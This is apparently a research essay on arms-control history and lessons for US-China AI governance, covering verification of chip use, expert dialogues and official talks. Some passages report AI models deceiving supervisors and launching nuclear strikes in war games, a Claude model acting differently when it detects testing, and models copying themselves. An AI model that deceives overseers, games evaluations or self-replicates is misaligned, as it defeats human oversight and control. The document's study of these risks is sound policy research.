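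The disclosure's effect on Soviet practice is uncertain. The Soviet leadership already kept its warheads under tight political control and had its own reasons to want locks. A rival can also accept a safety design without using it. Even the American armed forces were slow to use the locks. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed their use for years, and that officers may have deliberately set some codes to all zeros.

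In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with other countries in some cases and not in others. He argues that it depends on how complicated the technology is. A government can transfer a simple device by describing it in public. A complicated one also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. The recipient's engineers have to work with the people who built it and ask them questions, and the answers come close to revealing secrets about the weapon. Both governments must then trust their scientists not to reveal too much, and Ding finds that this trust comes from existing scientific networks.

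The locks became harder to share as engineers moved them deep inside the warhead and added features that disable the warhead after several wrong codes. An American who explained a modern lock would also be explaining part of a modern bomb. When Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with locks in the 1990s, the US government refused. After 2001 it gave Pakistan fences, detectors and training, but not its advanced locks. Pakistani officials also worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch.

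### Working in each other's laboratories

Complicated transfers did succeed in Russia. American and Soviet weapons scientists had met in 1988 during the Joint Verification Experiment, when each team measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons laboratories could barely pay their staff, and American officials feared that bomb material or the people who knew how to use it would go abroad. In February 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories, including Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos, visited one another.

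The scientists started with joint physics experiments on extremely strong magnetic fields, a subject on which the Russians had a great deal to teach. In 1994 they moved on to protecting plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Soviet sites had relied on guards, closed cities and fear of the police, and many lacked an accurate inventory. The joint teams installed radiation detectors at gates, tamper-evident seals and computerised records. An agreement that December allowed exchanges on the safety and security of warheads. Much of this work continued for two decades, until Russia ended most of it in 2014 after its annexation of Crimea badly damaged relations with the United States.

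This sequence fits Ding's theory well, since the scientists became colleagues before they discussed anything close to a warhead. But the Russian government was also short of money, the Americans were paying, and neither side then regarded the other as its main enemy. As with Pugwash, nobody can say how much the scientists' contacts contributed on their own.

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the two countries began cooperating after the political opening of the early 1970s, the United States was ahead in every nuclear field and China was a latecomer eager to learn. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories in the 1990s ended amid American accusations of espionage. Work on guarding civilian nuclear material was more successful, and in 2011 the governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre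 in Beijing. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe a Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt partly with nuclear and radiological terrorism.

Official engagement on the subject has since stopped. In July 2026 experts from both countries met at the centre for a Track II dialogue, according to NTI (2026), the American non-profit that helped to organise it. Such meetings transfer little technology, but if Ding is right, they maintain the personal contacts that a later transfer would need. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson from the history of the locks.

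### Building verification tools together

A verification tool is itself a protective technology, and rivals have a particular reason to develop it jointly, since each will suspect a device the other built alone.

In July 1989 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had already jointly placed seismometers near test sites, arranged for American physicists to board a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The physicists held a detector above a launch tube and picked up gamma rays from the nuclear warhead of a cruise missile inside. The test showed that inspectors could confirm the presence of a warhead without opening anything, but the gamma rays also carried information about the warhead's materials. To protect that information, American and Russian laboratories later worked on an information barrier, a sealed unit that processes the measurement and displays only whether the object passes.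 Such a barrier is a way to meet both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions, high detection and little exposure of secrets.

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used a cruder detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the SS-20's three warheads gave off neutrons in a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. Measuring this difference revealed little about how the warheads worked.

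### Common standards, and weapons left unbuilt

Standards let rivals agree on what good protection looks like while keeping their own systems private. Bucknall and colleagues cite international standards for cryptography, under which countries agreed on security requirements but kept control of how they met them. A standard can also favour whoever writes it. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese firms and officials pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union that China could then enforce against foreign companies within China, though the researchers consider such misuse the exception.

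Governments have occasionally agreed to leave a technology undeveloped. Sandberg's examples include the 1977 convention against hostile modification of the environment and the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the protocol as a rare ban on a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. Interest in blinding lasers has stayed low since, although some states have developed weapons that dazzle people temporarily. Militarily useful weather modification still doesn't exist.

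These successes were fairly easy, because armies had tried seeding clouds in Vietnam and found it unreliable, and few badly wanted to blind enemy soldiers. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it and when a single authority can enforce the rule. Advanced AI meets only part of the first condition. It needs large data centres, but demand for it is enormous and many companies are building it.

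### What rivals in AI could share

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of rivals cooperating on technical AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They then examine four areas of work.

| Area | What cooperation would gain | What might leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Tools that both sides trust and can fit to their own equipment | Details of chips and data-centre security; hidden flaws that let a cheat appear to comply |
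| Protocols and best practice | Shared definitions of an incident or an unacceptable risk | Little capability, but a country may bend the rules to suit its own industry |
| Shared infrastructure | Pooled computing power and research results that others can reproduce | Software and computing power that also help to build stronger systems |
| Evaluations | Test results that other countries can reuse, in more languages | Methods that bring out a model's full ability; targets for anyone seeking a dangerous capability |

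They judge verification research and protocols the easier areas, but much depends on the project. Two countries could test models for false or biased answers without revealing much, while a joint test of skill at cyberattacks might require each to describe its own weak points. It can also be hard to predict what a project will reveal. For example, evaluators want to know the most a model can do, so they look for prompts that improve its performance. Developers have since added one of these prompts, "think step by step", to the standing instructions of some commercial systems.

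These are the reasoned opinions of 22 specialists, who did not measure how much capability any past cooperation had transferred. They also left it to others to assess the benefits fully, so the areas they rank as least risky may not be where cooperation would do most good. RAND is more cautious and suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters with China altogether and discuss risk management protocols and incident reporting instead. The two disagree mainly about verification research. RAND's advice would protect American chip technology, but each country would then design its verification tools alone and have little reason to believe the other's results.

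### Checking limits on computing power

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which inspectors can count. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how owners use these chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training data and settings. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the declared training to check that each stretch led from one snapshot to the next. Snapshots from undeclared training would not match any record.

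In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compares the obstacles to such a scheme with those that nuclear inspectors overcame. Governments might not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems would be manageable if experts first developed a secure and affordable way to inspect chips without revealing what companies are doing with them, and a limited verification system that governments could quickly expand.

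The nuclear record supports starting small, since every strong verification system that Baker examined grew out of a weaker one. But it also shows the risk of relying on a weak system. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes at first concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system only after learning how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems, although undetected violations would not appear in the record.

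Researchers have moved from proposals to measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a processor designed for AI, to examine whether an inspector could check that a chip is doing the work its owner declared, such as answering users' requests, and is not training a new model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. A sufficiently detailed recording could reveal more than the type of work, since code-breakers have long extracted secret keys from chips by measuring their power use. A treaty would therefore probably need something like the information barrier here as well, even though a meter on a power cable sounds much less intrusive than an inspector with access to the software.

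*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a piece of data. An inspector who did not read the data at the time can use it to confirm later that a company has handed over the same data. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust, which would be hard to find when one side designs most of the chips. It provides evidence of what went in and out, but the parties would still have to agree on which work the rules should allow.

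None of these methods would find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects large clusters to be known and monitored, but small secret ones could escape. It also identifies better training data as a source of dangerous capability that inspectors could easily miss. Counting chips becomes less useful as dangerous projects need smaller clusters, and Baker recognises that any limit on computing power may have to fall as algorithms become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading detection, and an experiment on a single chip whose operator cooperates is far from a test against such a state.

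Even with perfect monitoring of chips, it would still be hard to tell harmful uses from harmless ones, a problem that also troubled the biological weapons talks. A current meter might show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect dangerous models in advance.

### When protection is hard to recognise

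All of this assumes that experts can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and they have often been wrong. The arms controllers concluded that missile defence, which most people saw as purely protective, would tempt its owner to strike first. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth bombers.

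Well-informed people can disagree widely about which technologies should come first. In a 2002 essay, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help to control the dangers of nanotechnology and other inventions. Sandberg later wrote that disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a way to make it safe. Both recommend getting the order right, but they would give a research funder very different advice. AI seems a poor candidate for this kind of planning by Sandberg's own criteria, because he expects predictions to be most reliable when a safeguard acts directly on the danger and least reliable for general-purpose technologies.

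Safety research can also make a system more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly, began largely as a way to make AI do what people want. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as safety work that also improves performance. It made chatbots much more helpful, and far more people used them. Suppose a safety method cuts each system's accident rate by 40 per cent, and companies therefore install twice as many systems. Total accidents would rise by 20 per cent. The method would reduce total accidents only if use grew by less than about two-thirds.

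Nuclear locks raise the same problem. They made the weapons in Europe much safer against theft and rogue pilots, which made it easier to justify keeping them there. A country that trusts its locks may also be more willing to disperse its weapons in a crisis. Few people would prefer nuclear weapons without locks for these reasons, but the benefit of a safeguard depends partly on how its owner behaves once it has the safeguard.

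The objection is much stronger against some projects than others. Locks, seals and neutron detectors don't make a weapon more powerful, and tools that check how a company uses its chips do little to make a model more capable. Experts can be fairly confident in promoting these. They should be much less confident about methods that make a model more reliable or more obedient, because an army would want those qualities too.

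When experts fail to foresee a danger, they can still respond to what they observe. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) held that the approach may be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Car makers added seat belts and airbags after decades of accidents showed the need for them. Responding after the fact works for dangers that kill a few people at a time, but it helps little with a technology that might do its worst damage the first time it causes harm.

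In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that when civilian and military uses are almost impossible to separate, leading states and companies could form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. Experts could design the markings, but an army that gains from disguising its systems would have good reason to leave them off, so the cartel would also need a way to detect unmarked systems.

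## Do AI experts in the United States and China form an epistemic community?

Two rivals can limit a technology neither fully understands only if their experts agree on what makes it dangerous. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, concluded from the nuclear record that organised epistemic communities can catalyse arms control for military AI. He also concluded that many military AI systems will keep having accidents caused by their own complexity, so a government's assurance of "meaningful human control" is largely inadequate. This makes the experts' job harder, since they would have to agree on limits for systems whose failures they can't foresee.

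Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help lead arms control research, because diplomats cannot limit a capability that nobody has defined. They also suggest that AI systems might one day take part in epistemic communities and help manage conflicting objectives. But the evidence they cite counts against doing this soon. They describe war games in which five language models, playing national leaders, all escalated, and a later study of twelve models in which some deceived their supervisors or disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. Experts have authority because others accept their statements as honest evidence, and nobody can yet assume that a model's statements are honest.

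AI experts in the United States and China partly satisfy Haas's four criteria for an epistemic community. Those who meet with counterparts from the other country share values and a rough account of the danger AI poses. However, they have no common test of how dangerous a system is, and they agree on a policy aim only when it is kept general.

### Who takes part

The nearest thing to a joint community is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that four scientists started in 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two are Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories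 of the first four statements, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth meeting.

| Meeting | Signatories | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | Coordinated global action to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
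| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | Treat AI safety as a global public good, and make developers show that their systems are safe |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | The four founders and others | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

Fewer than 60 people signed any of the first four statements, and only six signed all four. Cross would count the repeated meetings as a sign of cohesion, but the group is not evenly divided between the United States and China. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, its best-known Western members, work in Canada, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States.

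A second, larger group wrote a list of research priorities after a conference in Singapore in May 2026. The list, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. All the contributors took part as individuals. The steering committee included the four founders of IDAIS.

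The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is the most formal of these efforts. It reviews the scientific evidence and does not recommend policies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its authors. China nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the United States did not.

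### The Chinese members

Several Chinese members are close to the state. Fu Ying, who signed three of the first four IDAIS statements, is a former vice foreign minister. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance. Two of the Shanghai signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials.

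China also has the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial domestic challenges as well as geopolitical tension.

Worry about losing control of AI extends beyond this circle. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. Yet Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a report on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, records him warning that self-improving AI could escape control. The Chinese government could more easily treat this worry as a foreign idea if only the scientists who travel to foreign conferences shared it.

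Chinese leaders now use similar language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as telling a 2026 forum that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It also quotes an earlier Chinese statement asking that people keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations. But WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also calls for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

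These phrases may not mean quite what Western scientists mean by them. In Chinese policy, "controllable" technology can also mean technology that the state supervises or that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. A leader could sincerely want controllable AI in those senses while giving little thought to a system that resists being switched off.

### Values and causes

The signatories share values, as Haas's first criterion requires. They think governments should put preventing catastrophe ahead of national advantage, at least in safety research. In Venice they asked states to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from the wider competition over AI capabilities (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024)).

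They also share an outline of what might go wrong. In the 2023 statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces, they wrote of malicious users, reckless competition and a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. The following year they turned this into red lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

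1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
3. substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

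The Shanghai statement was about AI systems that deceive their makers, while the later London statement was mostly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI to attack. In London, the scientists mentioned loss of control only as a later risk. Attacks by such people had become more urgent, and they were also easier to agree on because both governments fear them. The group did not have to settle how likely AI is to escape control, the question experts disagree about most.

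The *International AI Safety Report* records that disagreement, warning that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely (Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write it, have argued elsewhere that AI is a normal technology which will spread slowly and stay under human control. The report is a good guide to the evidence, but the people who wrote it do not share one theory of the danger. Bengio has acknowledged that AI researchers have less scientific consensus to offer governments than climate scientists do (Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*).

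### How representative are they?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, suggests that many share the signatories' concern but fewer share their sense of urgency. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. On one wording of the question, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put that chance at 10 per cent or more. About 70 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

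Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and they answered in late 2023, before much of the progress that alarmed the London signatories. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas respondents a year earlier had said 2060. Forecasts this unstable are a weak basis for a treaty meant to last for decades, though this shift was towards the signatories' view.

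*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey by Severin Field, helps explain the disagreement. Field asked 111 AI experts about safety arguments and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they might not be able to control. About 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. This idea is a large part of the case for expecting AI to seek power, and most of the experts had apparently not considered it.

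A 2016 survey of 352 researchers, also led by Grace, provides some evidence of a national difference. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in about 74. Such a gap matters to negotiators because a government that expects a danger soon has more reason to give something up for protection against it. The survey is too old to show whether the gap still exists.

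Most of the field therefore agrees with the signatories' call for more safety research. The signatories broadly share causal beliefs, which is the second criterion for an epistemic community, but the profession as a whole does not.

### No equivalent of yield

Haas's third criterion is that experts agree on how to weigh evidence. Nuclear experts could express a bomb's yield in kilotons and a missile's range in kilometres. They argued about how to estimate these numbers, but they knew what the numbers meant. The inspectors who told one Soviet missile from another measured the neutrons it emitted, which any trained person could do again to check the result. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are trying to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

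Testers instead give models tasks and score the results. Casper and Mindermann explain why these scores measure danger poorly. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what the model could do, and current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Scores also depend on the tools and instructions testers supply, and some models now detect when they are being tested and act differently. When Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined one of Anthropic's Claude models, the model's outputs mentioned the testing so often that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

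Rare behaviour would be a problem even with an honest model. If a system did something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, testers who ran 1,000 trials would miss it about nine times in ten. At a million uses a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

Experts have no agreed measure of when a model has crossed the first of the Beijing red lines, on self-replication. In 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. They concluded that both models had crossed the line. The following year, Britain's AI Security Institute tested a longer chain of skills, including obtaining computing power and money and keeping the copies running. It found that the models managed many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat. The two teams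 could both be right, because the red line does not specify how much help a model may have or what counts as a copy.

The Singapore group partly reconciled these findings. Pan was a contributor, and Casper and Mindermann cite both studies as evidence about particular skills, not about whether current systems could escape control. Agreeing on what such studies show is how a community begins to develop common tests. But the other red lines are worded just as loosely, with terms such as "unduly" and "substantially". In London, the signatories warned that AI could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that some damage was now likely, but they did not say whether any system had crossed their red line on cyberattacks.

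The two countries could also end up with separate ways of measuring AI safety. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a safety benchmark from a Beijing institute and a risk management framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, while American companies set their own thresholds. The London signatories asked each leading country to build its own testing capacity. Separate testing protects secrets, but without agreed methods it could lead to a quarrel like the one in 1959, when American and Soviet seismologists each fitted their own equation to a few explosions.

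The English and Chinese versions of the London statement give different figures for what is at stake. The English text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), refers to "trillions of dollars" and "millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a slip, but negotiators would not have let a treaty give a missile's range as 500 kilometres in one language and 5,000 in the other. Neither figure came from an estimate that both sides had checked, so the AI experts fail the third criterion most clearly.

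### Agreement on research, less on policy

Some experts, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Others want to control the pace of AI development. The Venice signatories suggested that, above a certain level of capability, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before further training or release. In London they proposed legally binding thresholds for hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release.

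The Singapore group worked on research and technical practice. Its members recommended better tests, shared reporting of incidents and ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt them. Casper and Mindermann call the result a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and exclude AI policy research. That choice probably allowed employees of rival companies to contribute. The postwar economists similarly made progress by turning from trade to money.

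Many researchers want faster AI development. When Grace and colleagues asked them what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 38 per cent chose a faster pace, 35 per cent a slower one and 27 per cent the current one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations for a 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank building their countries' capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. The American official who spoke there stressed adoption and economic growth.

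These aims overlap. Bengio could sign the call for a prohibition, the London statement and the Singapore priorities without contradicting himself, because a ban, a delay and a standard would all need better tests. But the experts disagree about what governments should do about the next large training run. In 1960, by contrast, Wiesner could name the weapon that a treaty should forbid. The AI experts have a common policy enterprise in Haas's sense only for research, testing and the prevention of attacks by third parties, and not yet for limits on what the two countries themselves may build.

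### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Fujimoto and Benz accept that no analogy captures AI fully, and defend the nuclear one partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about it. That is a good reason to use the analogy in teaching, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work for AI. They take three differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies are developing AI, it is digital and needs less visible infrastructure than a bomb, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

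Private ownership changes whom the experts have to persuade. The American strategists convinced McNamara, who bought the missiles. Today, companies decide what to train, and they employ many of the people who would advise on limits. AI also has paying customers, which missile interceptors never did. Casper and Mindermann estimate that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400 per cent in a year. A limit on AI would cost companies and their customers a great deal, whereas the limit on missile defence saved the government money.

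AI is developing so fast that experts have little time to build a consensus. The seismologists who designed the test-ban network worked together for two decades, while the London signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

The largest difference is that AI experts have no agreed equivalent of mutual destruction. In the 1960s it was obvious that 100 warheads would ruin a country's largest cities. With AI, one leader may fear that the rival will win and another that both will lose control, and these beliefs lead to opposite policies. To use invented numbers, suppose that breaking an agreement to slow down would bring a country an advantage worth 50 units but add some chance of a disaster, which would mean a loss of 500. The country gains on average by cheating if that added chance is below 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues asked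 about the total risk from AI, not the risk from one broken agreement, but the researchers they surveyed split roughly in half over whether even the total risk was as high as 10 per cent.

Dan Hendrycks, who signed the Shanghai statement, and colleagues have proposed a substitute, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. States would hold back from trying to dominate through AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. Nuclear deterrence works as long as nobody attacks, but under this proposal a government would have to attack before any harm had occurred. It would also have to rely on its own estimate of how close a rival was to dominance. Nuclear powers can count each other's missiles, while AI experts have no accepted way to make that estimate.

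Accidents involving military AI are also harder to explain. In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected American missiles, and investigators eventually traced the error to sunlight on clouds. Fujimoto and Benz cite the policy researcher Chris Meserole, who also sat on the Singapore steering committee, for the argument that a country whose military AI caused an accident might be unable to convince its rival that it was unintended. American and Chinese security experts in a joint dialogue raised a similar case in September 2026. They warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). That month, American officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk, but the summit between Presidents Trump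 and Xi ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*, 2026).

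## What have AI expert networks changed in government policy?

Since 2023, governments have acted more on AI research and testing than on limits to what they build. This roughly matches what the experts agree on, but it is hard to show that they caused it. They have published so many proposals that almost anything a government does will resemble one of them. If experts had proposed 80 per cent of the measures a government might plausibly take, a government that ignored them and took ten measures would still seem to have followed their advice about eight times. Better evidence would be a record of experts passing an idea to officials, or of officials changing their plans after hearing it.

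### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement the two countries had made together.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American expert body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had proposed almost exactly this three years earlier. Its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. In 2022 the Biden administration committed to human control in its Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France made the same commitment. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

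Experts also discussed military AI with Chinese counterparts. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua University centre headed by Fu Ying began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Fu and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, wrote in December 2020 that the participants had discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, has also taken part.

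The American side is well documented, since the commission's idea reappeared in official policy and then in Lima. On the Chinese side, the evidence is that well-connected people had discussed related subjects for five years. No public record shows that any of them persuaded Xi, and the evidence on Pugwash has the same gap.

Both governments also gave up very little by making the promise. The commission described human control as existing American policy, and few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and that China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. They were still able to agree on the promise while these talks were suspended.

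The timing also suggests that experts did not decide the matter. In November 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to make a similar pledge at their summit in California, but they did not. The idea was as available then as it was when they met in Lima. The Lima statement has no verification provisions, and it leaves governments free to use AI to interpret warnings and recommend responses. A president with a few minutes to decide and only an AI system's summary to go on would still meet the statement's requirement for human control.

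Trump and Xi have apparently widened the promise. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is an American official's account, and neither side has explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The pledge may not require much, because armies could still use weapons that choose their own targets once a person has ordered the operation.

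On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's line that a nuclear war cannot be won, but the Arms Control Association found that it included no steps towards limiting weapons.

### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

Unofficial talks on AI also came before official ones. In July and October 2023 the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, brought staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere to Geneva to meet Chinese experts. The Financial Times later reported that the American and Chinese governments knew about the meetings. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the only such meeting under Biden.

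In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place that September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither limits what a country may build.

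The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the Chinese one refers to AI and the American one refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Experts would probably not have chosen it, because on AI researchers' definition of superintelligence, an "SI incident" might not include any accident with today's models, while on Trump's it could include a chatbot's mistake.

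AI expert networks can claim more credit for the agenda of the US-China talks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In May, the scientists who met in Singapore had recommended shared testing methods and incident reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank where Kelly and colleagues work, also has a long-running project on crisis communications between governments.

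One of at least three other explanations is a near-disaster at sea. According to CNN, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already on their way to intercept the ship when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that CNN published the story on 18 September, negotiators met on the 20th and the agreement appeared on the 26th. Neither government has linked these events. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, so the news story cannot explain that decision, although American officials may have known about the incident by then.

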